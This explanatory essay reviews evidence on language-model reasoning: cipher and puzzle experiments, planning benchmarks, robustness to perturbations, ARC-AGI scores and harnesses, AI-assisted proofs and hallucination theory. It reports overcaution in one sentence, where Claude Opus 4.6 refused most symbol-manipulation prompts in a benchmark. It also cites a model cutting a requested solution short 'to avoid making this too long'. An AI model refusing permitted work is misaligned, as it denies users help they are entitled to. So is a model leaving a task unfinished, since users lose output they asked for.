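None of this applies to the results for the irrelevant clause, which Długosz and colleagues did not study. A fall of 63 points is not due to chance. A better objection to those results is that some of the problems are ambiguous. One asks how much more 10 loaves at \$9 cost than 10 muffins at \$3, "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer is \$60. Both o1 models left out the donated items and answered \$39, but the "if" would probably mislead some pupils too. The kiwi problem is clearer, so ambiguity is a weaker explanation for the models' errors on it.

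### Common and rare ciphers

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues argued that a system trained to predict text should do better at tasks and answers that are common in text, even where frequency ought not to matter.

A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13, known as rot-13, turns "stay" into "fgnl". People have long used it online to hide spoilers and the answers to riddles, so it appears often in training text. A shift of 2 turns "stay" into "uvca" and is much rarer. The procedure is the same, and a shift of 2 is easier for a person counting on their fingers, but GPT-4 did far better with rot-13. GPT-4 also decoded 51% of messages when the hidden sentence was a likely one and only 13% when it was unlikely, although the cipher determines every letter either way.

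McCoy and colleagues find it remarkable that word-predicting models can decode rot-13 at all, and they do not present their results as a debunking. A bias towards likely sentences also helps people make sense of a smudged letter, but it causes errors when the correct text is unlikely, as with a password or a part number.

The same researchers tested o1 in 2024. It was much better at rare variants of common tasks, but the bias remained. It decoded 92% of the most likely messages and 47% of the least likely, and tended to write longer chains of thought in the unlikely cases. No one seems to have published a repeat of the test on the leading models of 2026.

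### Four puzzles of rising difficulty

The most disputed experiment of this kind came from Apple in June 2025. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a similar model without the reasoning training. It also tested the reasoning model o3-mini.

They distrusted the usual mathematics exams. Models had scored lower on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, while human contestants had scored higher, so the older questions may have leaked into the training data. With puzzles, the researchers could raise the difficulty one step at a time and have a program check every move. They used four:

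- **Tower of Hanoi.** Move a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one.
- **Checker Jumping.** Swap $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers on a line with one empty space. This takes $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves.
- **River Crossing.** Take $n$ actors and their $n$ agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with somebody else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
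- **Blocks World.** Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order, moving only the top block of a stack.

Tower of Hanoi has a short solution that produces a very long list. To move $n$ disks, you move the top $n-1$ to the spare peg, move the largest disk, and then move the other $n-1$ on top of it. The number of moves is therefore

$$M(n) = 2M(n-1) + 1, \qquad M(1) = 1,$$

which gives $M(n) = 2^n - 1$. Five disks need 31 moves, 8 need 255, 10 need 1,023 and 15 need 32,767.

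On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and wrote less. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. Beyond a certain puzzle size, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved Tower of Hanoi with 5 disks, but began to fail at around 8. It failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, and typically made its first illegal move around move four.

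As the puzzles got harder, the models wrote longer chains of thought, but close to the point where their accuracy collapsed they began to write shorter ones, even though most of their 64,000-token allowance was unused. When Shojaee and colleagues put the solution procedure in the prompt, so that a model only had to follow it, the models still failed at about the same puzzle size. The researchers concluded that current methods may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

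Marcus wrote about the result in the Guardian within days. He noted that AI programs had solved Tower of Hanoi in 1957, and thought that systems that could not solve it reliably were very unlikely to lead to AGI.

### Replies to Apple

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), is a short paper that credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. It makes one plainly correct objection, that Apple's first version included river-crossing puzzles with no solution (more than five pairs and a boat for three) and scored them as failures. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed those cases, but they say their finding survives because the models collapsed at three pairs, which is solvable.

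Lawsen also argues that the models reached their token limit. At about ten tokens a move, the full list for 15 disks takes some 330,000 tokens, five times the limit, so no model could have written it out. Apple's team now leaves out puzzles with more than 12 disks. But 8 disks need only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that the models cut their answers short, citing one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early would produce a correct but unfinished list. In Apple's data, however, the models made wrong moves, often around the 40th or 50th of the 255 needed for 8 disks.

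A more promising explanation is that small slips multiply, as they do on any test that counts only a perfect answer. With independent errors and 99.5% accuracy per move, the chances are:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 31 | 86% |
| 7 | 127 | 53% |
| 8 | 255 | 28% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% |

A graph of these numbers looks like a collapse of reasoning, although the model is equally good at every move. Shojaee and colleagues reply that DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when they removed the randomness from its choice of words. But a model can make mistakes without any randomness, so this doesn't settle the matter. Their results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are harder to explain with a constant error rate. The model got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12, so it got worse at the same procedure when the puzzle was bigger.

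Lawsen then asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though he says he could not afford enough trials for a proper sample. Apple's team compares asking for a program to a student wanting to use software in an exam on integration. The program is also in many textbooks, so models may be able to write it from memory alone.

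Both sides have a point, because they are testing different things. The models could state the rule but could not carry it out by themselves for hundreds of steps. This supports Marcus's view of what a network does unaided. It is poor evidence for the dead-end claim, because that claim is about systems that can use tools, and a system that writes and runs a correct program has solved the puzzle.

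In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, an independent team, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), tried to separate the explanations by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, then continuing from the position it had reached. Each answer was short, but the model still failed consistently from about 8 disks. Two copies taking turns did even worse, often making legal moves back and forth without making progress. The test covered only one model, with ten attempts per puzzle size, but the results suggest that output length is not the whole explanation.

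Their River Crossing results showed the opposite. On solvable versions, Gemini reliably got 100 pairs across in a four-person boat. This is easier than it sounds, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others over one pair at a time, in 197 nearly identical crossings. The model had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where few solutions exist and it has to search for one. So the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, as Lawsen had also argued.

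Later in 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used software built around GPT-4.1 mini, a small model with no special reasoning training, to solve the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi in 1,048,575 moves without an error. Each call to the model produced one move from the current position, and the software chose the move by a vote among several calls. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the system only had to execute it. Few office jobs can be broken into such small steps with a known rule for each. *LEAD* (2026) also studies models' weakness at executing a strategy given in the prompt. It compares single steps done in isolation with longer stretches in which the model sees its earlier work.

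Nobody seems to have published results for the leading models of 2026 on Apple's four puzzles. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) uses nine similar puzzles, including Tower of Hanoi, but it tests models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Apple had already tested, and Kimi K2. It is therefore unknown how complex these puzzles must be before the newest models' accuracy collapses. Planning tests give some indirect evidence.

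### Blocks under false names

Since 2022, Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University had been testing whether models can plan. Their *PlanBench* (2022) includes Blocksworld, a block-stacking task much like Apple's, and GPT-4 failed most versions of the task. The group also made a disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the rules but renames everything, a change that doesn't affect a conventional planning program. For instance, picking up a block becomes "attack" and putting it down becomes "succumb".

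Early models solved almost none of the disguised problems. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reported that o1-preview solved 97.8% of ordinary Blocksworld problems, 52.8% of the disguised ones, and 37.3% when random strings replaced the misleading words. These problems had at most five blocks. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved all of them in about a quarter of a second each, according to *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), while o1-preview needed over a minute on disguised ones.

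Newer models have produced very different results. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new problems in eight areas, some with hundreds of blocks, and gave the models no tools. They then replaced all the names with random strings.

| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
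| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |
| Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner | 234 | 234 | 0% |

Gemini sometimes recognized the original puzzle from its structure. Its chain of thought often named the puzzle in four of the eight areas, but never in the other four. Its net loss was seven problems in each group of areas, so recognition can't explain most of its success.

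The lengths of the plans matter for the argument about Apple's puzzles. GPT-5 wrote one valid plan of 1,729 steps, for a problem about lifts, which is longer than the solution for 10 disks. A model without tools can now produce a long sequence, but this plan was GPT-5's longest by far, and one success is little evidence of reliability. The conventional planners still need much less computation, usually solving a problem within seconds on an ordinary processor, and are clearly better at finding the shortest plan.

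Progress also varies between companies. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% of a selection of PlanBench problems, including Mystery Blocksworld, with or without a conventional planner. GPT-5.4 did much worse without the planner. With it, GPT-5.4 solved every problem in three of the four sets and over 90% in the other. Marcus could fairly cite this result in favour of hybrid systems.

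### What still changes the answers

Irrelevant material now disrupts strong models much less. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) starts from the same 100 arithmetic problems as Mirzadeh and colleagues. When the researchers added distracting context, only GPT-4o-mini's performance collapsed, while o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash held up. The distractions differed from those in the kiwi test, so this is not an exact repeat. The two models that held up date from 2025, and no exact repeat seems to exist for the leading models of 2026.

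The closest substitute is *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), which adds irrelevant context to questions for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's average accuracy moved by half a point or less at every setting. GPT-5.4 lost 2.1 points with its reasoning switched off and at most 0.6 with it on. The title refers to individual answers that can change without affecting the average. If the extra text makes five right answers wrong and five wrong answers right, the score stays the same even though ten answers have changed for no good reason. This instability matters much more to someone who must defend a particular decision than to someone comparing models.

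Changes to the text itself still lower accuracy. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) alters AIME problems in 13 ways that disrupt how the text is laid out or written. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while downloadable models lost far more, and some dropped to zero on certain changes. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mainly because it refused to answer most prompts that involved manipulating symbols, so most of that drop doesn't reflect mistakes in reasoning.

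*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that simulated typing errors also lower scores. GPT-5.4 lost an average of 14.7 points with its reasoning mode on, the largest drop among the leading systems tested. Scores fell most on school arithmetic. The sample was only 100 questions, and a typing error can remove information needed for the answer, so part of the drop may have nothing to do with reasoning. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a longer chain of thought will make up for typing errors in a question.

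Gemini 3.1 Pro solved new planning tasks full of random strings, which it should not have been able to do if models only matched memorised problems. But the strings still affected performance, which would not happen if models applied rules the way a conventional program does. The gap between performance on familiar problems and on changed versions has shrunk greatly in the best models, mostly since companies began training them to reason. It remains wide in many cheaper models that businesses also use.

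### People are thrown off too

Mirzadeh and colleagues write that they would not expect so much variation from a school pupil who really understood the mathematics, but they did not test any pupils. Around 1980, French researchers asked 97 primary school children how old the captain of a ship was if it carried 26 sheep and 10 goats. Of these children, 76 calculated an age from the numbers. They had apparently learned that every number in a school problem should be used, and Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect something similar of the models.

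Adults also depend on familiar content. In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox asked students which of four cards they must turn over to check a rule. When the rule was about the legal drinking age, nearly three quarters chose correctly. When letters and numbers replaced the drinks and ages, none did, although the logic was the same. People can therefore fail when only the content of a problem changes, as it does in Mystery Blocksworld. They also make mistakes on ordinary Blocksworld. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports a preliminary human baseline of 78%.

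Some models now answer more consistently when a problem is changed. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) varied the content of causal reasoning problems, partly by adding irrelevant material, and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered almost identically across all eight conditions. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was less consistent, but its answers varied less when it wrote out its reasoning.

Marcus conceded in his newsletter that many people would also fail Tower of Hanoi with 8 disks, but replied that we invented computers to do long, tedious calculations without mistakes. That is a fair demand to make of a product, but general intelligence is a different standard, since people have it without being able to make the 255 correct moves in a row that the puzzle requires. The human comparison therefore weakens these experiments as evidence that models cannot reason. It does not reassure a company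 that wants a model to do its accounts, because the company would not let a distracted person do them unchecked either.

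## Whether models solve new problems, and whether scale is the reason

Altering a familiar problem shows how much a model depends on what it has already seen. Another test of general ability is to give the model a new problem. François Chollet has written puzzles for this since 2019, and AI companies have recently tried their models on mathematical problems that nobody had solved. The best models now do well at both, but critics and companies disagree about why.

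### Chollet's definition and his puzzles

In "On the Measure of Intelligence" (2019), Chollet argued that skill at a task says little about intelligence, because a developer can buy skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His full formula averages over many tasks, but its core is a ratio:

$$\text{intelligence} \sim \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

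Generalisation difficulty is how far the task differs from what the system has practised. Priors are what the system knew at the start, and experience is the practice it has had. If two beginners reach the same standard at chess, one after 50 games and the other after 5,000, the first is more intelligent by this measure.

The puzzles he published with the paper, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), show a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns each input into its output, then apply it to a new grid. Here is one pair from a puzzle in the public training set, with dots for black squares, G for green and Y for yellow:

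```
Input              Output
. . . . . .        . . . . . .
. . G . . .        . . G . . .
. G . G . .        . G Y G . .
. . G . G .        . . G Y G .
. . . G . .        . . . G . .
. . . . . .        . . . . . .
```

Where a green shape has a gap in it, the output leaves the inside black. An invented test grid for the same rule could look like this:

```
. G G G . . . . .
. G . G . G G G .
. G . G . G . . .
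. G G G . G G G .
```

The two squares inside the left-hand shape turn yellow, and the right-hand shape stays as it is because it's open on one side. Solving this takes only ideas that small children have, such as objects, counting, and inside versus outside. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the rules of other problems helps less than it does in a school exam.

### From 0% to above 90%, three times

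GPT-3 solved none of these puzzles in 2020 and GPT-4o solved only about 5% in 2024, although companies had greatly increased training compute in between. In *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, Afifi-Sabet recalls that Chollet thought at the time that language models were a dead end for AGI, and that OpenAI had set the field back by five to ten years by drawing money towards them.

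In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing per puzzle. OpenAI had trained it on three quarters of the public training puzzles, so the format was familiar. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, still considered the result a real advance in adapting to new tasks, but he didn't think o3 was AGI, because it failed some very easy puzzles.

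His foundation, ARC Prize, has since made two harder tests. ARC-AGI-2 has the same format, but a puzzle may combine several rules or make one rule depend on another. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so the player must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

| Date | Test | System | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | o3 preview, more compute | 87.5% |
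| May 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | o3 | about 3% |
| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Best commercial model | above 90% |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Best model at launch | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

The ARC-AGI-3 scores in the table all come from the foundation's standard harness. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the December one.

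High scores on ARC-AGI-2 don't require a giant model. The foundation also runs a yearly contest for programs that work offline. The 2025 winner scored 24%, and according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report by Chollet and colleagues, it relied heavily on artificially generated puzzles for training. The 2026 winner scored 91.25%. Faisal also mentions a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard. That model is about 20,000 times smaller than the larger DeepSeek-V4, and its score is close to Opus 4.5's a year earlier, though on a different set of puzzles.

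This result is evidence against the idea that only enormous pre-training runs can produce this ability. But it relied on generating masses of similar puzzles, and Chollet warned about raising scores with this kind of training data. A specialized model this small also can't do general tasks such as writing a letter.

### How much a harness changes

The early ARC-AGI-3 scores made the models look worse at learning than they were. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported ARC Prize's analysis of 160 games, in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1%. After OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also did badly, the company looked into the software around the model.

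OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two problems with the standard harness. It deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. When that record became too long, the harness dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used a summary instead of dropping the oldest part. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

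ARC Prize then began testing models in both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's memory features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With its memory intact, Astra did better without private reasoning than it did at maximum effort on the standard harness. On the standard harness, a little reasoning was worse than none, possibly because a model that can't reason privately writes more of its thinking into the notes, which are kept.

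The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which corrects the outlet's own earlier coverage, points out that the fair comparison between Astra and Sol is 62.7% against 7.8%. Many news reports instead compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, even though only Sol's score came from the standard harness. The fair comparison still shows a very large improvement between the two models.

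Which harness is fairer depends on the comparison. ARC Prize prefers the standard one for comparing companies, and thinks an AGI should be able to decide what to write down. For comparing models with people, OpenAI's version seems more reasonable, since the human players kept their memories between moves. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, a vendor's account of its own product, reports that Opus 5, given code tools, completed every level after writing 734 scripts for 25 games. These appear to be the public games, so the result isn't directly comparable with Opus 5's official 30.2%. It isn't directly comparable with the human results either, because the human players couldn't write programs.

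The number of actions taken is the measure most relevant to Chollet's definition. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and used the median number of actions among those who finished each level as a baseline. With OpenAI's memory features and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected this measure to keep distinguishing people from machines, and it acknowledges that Astra has reached human parity on it.

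But this counts only experience inside the game. Chollet's ratio also includes everything a system has practised before, and outsiders don't know how many similar games OpenAI used in training. Astra therefore learns these games quickly, though possibly after far more preparation than any human player had.

Chollet reviewed the foundation's post on Astra, which says that the model represents progress towards generalisation but "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The post's reason is that the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite goals. The next test, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027 and will test whether models can invent new ideas. The earlier tests were persuasive because ordinary people found them easy. Most people rarely invent anything, so a model may fail the new test without lacking an ability that people in general have.

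### Mathematics that nobody could look up

Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a collection of unpublished math problems with answers that a program can check. Its hardest level, Tier 4, contains research problems that could occupy a specialist for weeks. When Epoch AI introduced Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. OpenAI claims 98% for Astra, and Epoch AI's own figure is 97.6%. These scores aren't strictly comparable with the 2025 score, because Epoch AI corrected errors in June 2026 and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. OpenAI also paid for much of FrontierMath and has access to many of the problems, but a rise this large would be hard to explain by that alone.

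Testing models on open problems avoids the risk of leaked answers, but only if no solution has already been published. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing these problems, replied that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found the solutions in existing papers. Three months later, the mathematician Terence Tao reported that AI tools had solved Erdős problem 728 more or less on their own, and no one could find an earlier solution.

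Much larger claims followed in autumn 2026. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic separately announced that the exponential time hypothesis is false. This hypothesis concerns puzzles in which a solver must set $n$ yes-or-no switches to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three switches. It says that in the worst case the time needed grows at least as fast as $2^{\delta n}$, for some fixed $\delta$ above zero. Mowshowitz reports that both companies found methods whose time grows roughly as

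$$e^{\,c\,n/\sqrt{\log n}},$$

which is slightly slower growth and eventually beats any such $2^{\delta n}$. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped to propose the hypothesis, agreed to lead the checking of OpenAI's version with Ryan Williams of MIT. Most experts had believed the hypothesis, and at least 800 papers relied on it, so a model that merely repeated the usual view would have gone the other way. If the result holds up, it is very hard to explain as recall.

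### What people have checked in the Riemann proof

The best-documented case is the Riemann hypothesis of 1859. It concerns the function

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots,$$

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers, where the sum itself no longer works. Apart from some well-understood cases, the hypothesis says that every $s$ for which $\zeta(s) = 0$ has a real part of exactly ½. This limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, for example, and the hypothesis guarantees that a standard estimate of that number is off by at most about 1.1 million.

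In August, an unreleased version of Claude proved a related result after Anthropic staff asked it to attempt the hypothesis itself. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) says the work took a day and a half, about 60 subagents (copies of the model working on parts of the task) and 31 million tokens of output. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged the hypothesis no closer to a solution.

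On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note on his website saying that he and Claude had proved it. The note came with 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. He released no version for people to read. He said that a written draft was more than 250,000 pages long, then admitted three days later that he had been joking about the length.

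The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, certifies the proof as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities maintain the language and its main library of mathematics, and their checks covered the usual ways in which a computer proof can mislead:

- The library already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly this statement, and not an easier one that looks like it.
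- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same raw proof.
- Several checking programs by different developers accepted that raw proof. Two of them come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one, assuming standard set theory.

unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) adds that Andrew Sutherland of MIT checked all 175,187 files and found that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. The result also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis for a family called Dirichlet L-functions, though not every version that mathematicians have proposed. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and other Anthropic staff used Claude to cut the proof to about 76,000 lines, which passed the same kinds of check.

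An error in the proof now seems very unlikely, but few people understand the argument. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* noted that no mathematician had read the short version in full. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* describes a 265-page explanation by Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo that still lacks readable proofs of several steps. On 22 November, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

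Claude's share of the work is less certain than the proof, because Lean can't verify Alpöge's account of who did what. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge began from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. That proof used a technique from calculus that has no direct equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge says he found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and writes that near the end it "far outpaced me". He works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and had gone public the day before.

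The proof is still strong evidence against the view that these systems only repeat their training data, because there was no existing solution to repeat. It doesn't show that a model would have found the proof without an expert choosing the approach. Mathematics is also a favourable subject for models, since they can use a program to check which attempts fail.

### Training on answers that a program can check

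Reinforcement learning uses the same advantage during training. In a method that DeepSeek made popular, the model writes several answers to each question, and a program gives each a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training program then compares each reward with the group's average $\bar r$ and spread $\sigma$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

If two of eight answers are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets an $A_i$ of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes every token of the right answers more likely, including the reasoning before the result, and every token of the wrong ones less likely. If all eight answers are wrong, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from that question, so it can learn only from questions it already sometimes answers correctly.

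The ARC and mathematics results also depended on long chains of thought, many parallel attempts, and in some cases code. Several of these changed at once, so very different explanations remain possible.

### Marcus's claim of vindication

In July 2025, Gary Marcus published "How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI" in his newsletter. He argued that companies had got past the limits of language models by letting them write and run code, which makes them hybrids of the kind he had long recommended. One of his examples was xAI's Grok 4. The company reported that the model scored about 25% without tools and about 39% with them on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions.

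Supporters of scaling reply that the additions are another form of computing power. Engineers wrote Python, but they didn't write rules for the exam questions. Through pre-training and reinforcement learning, the model learned to decide when a program would help, write it and interpret the result. People did build the rules of geometrical deduction into AlphaGeometry. Richard Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" also includes search among the general methods that benefit from more computation.

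The ARC-AGI-3 results fit neither explanation completely. Neither harness in the table of Astra's scores supplied a code interpreter, so Astra reached 99.9% without the tool Marcus emphasised. But its notes were full of symbols, including a shorthand it invented with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", which records an ordered plan for moving coloured parts. Marcus can argue that symbols mattered, although nobody had to build them in.

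The reply about scaled compute is also incomplete. When OpenAI changed Sol's harness, the score almost tripled while the model wrote far less. The gain came from better memory, with less compute and no added rules.

Marcus's case is stronger in mathematics. Lean is a traditional symbolic program written by people, and almost nobody would believe a 17-million-line proof from a language model unless Lean had checked it. But the 2025 olympiad systems wrote gold-medal proofs in ordinary prose, so a model doesn't need a formal checker for every kind of proof.

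### Whether reinforcement learning adds anything new

Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University asked in 2025 whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use old ones more often. They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, and gave both many attempts at each problem. If a model makes $n$ attempts and $c$ are right, the estimated chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

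$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

The trained models were clearly better with one attempt, but with dozens or hundreds of attempts each, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. Suppose, for example, that a trained model always solves 70 of 100 problems and never the other 30, while its base model can solve 95 of the 100, but succeeds in only one attempt in twenty on each. The trained model scores 70 whether it gets one attempt or 100, and the base model's score rises from about 5 to about 94. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training they studied made models find good solutions more reliably but narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

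Lucky guesses can inflate scores when models get many attempts at each problem. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues read some of the base models' solutions to hard problems and found valid reasoning in most cases. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) instead counted an attempt only if the answer was correct and another model judged the reasoning correct too. By that measure, the trained model they examined stayed ahead of its base model on AIME problems however many attempts both had. Their result depends on how well the judging model spots bad reasoning.

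Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) also disputed the conclusion, by training for much longer on a wider range of tasks. Their small model learned to solve some logic puzzles that its starting model had failed on every attempt. The starting model had already learned from a stronger reasoning model's answers, so it wasn't a pure base model. Still, the study makes it doubtful that Yue and colleagues found a general limit. Their finding may apply only to short training on familiar mathematics.

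The dispute over whether a model already had an ability has limited importance for users. If a model finds a proof once in a thousand attempts and the proof checker Lean can verify it, the proof is as good as one found on the first attempt. For a task without a checker, raising the success rate from 5% to 70% makes a useless tool useful, whether or not the model had the ability before.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

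Comparing released products can't settle what caused the gains, because each new model differs from the last in size, data, training and software. A better experiment would start from one family of base models in several sizes and vary one thing at a time. The test problems would have to be written after training ended, and each system would need the same total computing budget.

| Change | Expected if scaled compute explains the gains | Expected if symbolic tools explain them |
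| --- | --- | --- |
| Take away code and formal checkers, and allow much more reasoning instead | Scores recover as the budget grows | Scores level off well below the original |
| Keep the tools, but use a base model a tenth of the size | Scores fall a lot | Scores fall only a little |
| Keep the tools, but give the model no extra training in using them | Scores fall, because the model has to learn when to use them | Most of the gain remains |

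The first change is the most informative. If Marcus is right, more reasoning by the same network shouldn't close the gap. The experiment would also need a version with better memory but no code, because memory alone made a large difference on ARC-AGI-3. The researchers could also use the experiment to test the claim by Yue and colleagues, by giving every base model thousands of attempts and having a formal checker reject lucky guesses.

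The large companies could run this test on their best models, but they would have to publish results about systems whose training they keep secret. Outsiders could run a smaller version on the openly published Olmo models. A 32-billion-parameter Olmo model might depend on tools in ways that a much larger model doesn't, so a result in Marcus's favour would still need testing at the scale of Astra or Claude.

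## Whether errors can become rare enough to rely on

Most work has no checker like Lean, so an employer needs to know how often a model is wrong. Critics press unreliability harder in public than any other point, and Marcus raised it in the Senate in 2023. Some say that language models are unreliable by nature, so training can reduce errors but never make them rare enough. That claim is partly mathematical, and the mathematics supports weaker conclusions than people often draw from it.

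### Facts that appear only once

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their explanation starts with pre-training. The training text mentions Einstein's birthday many times, but it may mention an ordinary person's only once, perhaps in an obituary, or never. No pattern connects names to dates, so a model can't work out a birthday it hasn't seen. But it has learned to imitate text in which people state dates confidently, so it produces a plausible date.

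How often this happens depends on how many facts the model has never seen, and Alan Turing found a way to estimate that. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings were the only sighting of their species, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Kalai and colleagues prove a similar result for arbitrary facts such as birthdays. With near certainty, the error rate of a base model is at least

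$$s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

Here $s$ is the share of training facts that appear exactly once, $E$ is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday) and $N$ is the number of training examples. If $s$ is 20% and $N$ is 100 million, the floor is about 18% when $\delta$ is zero.

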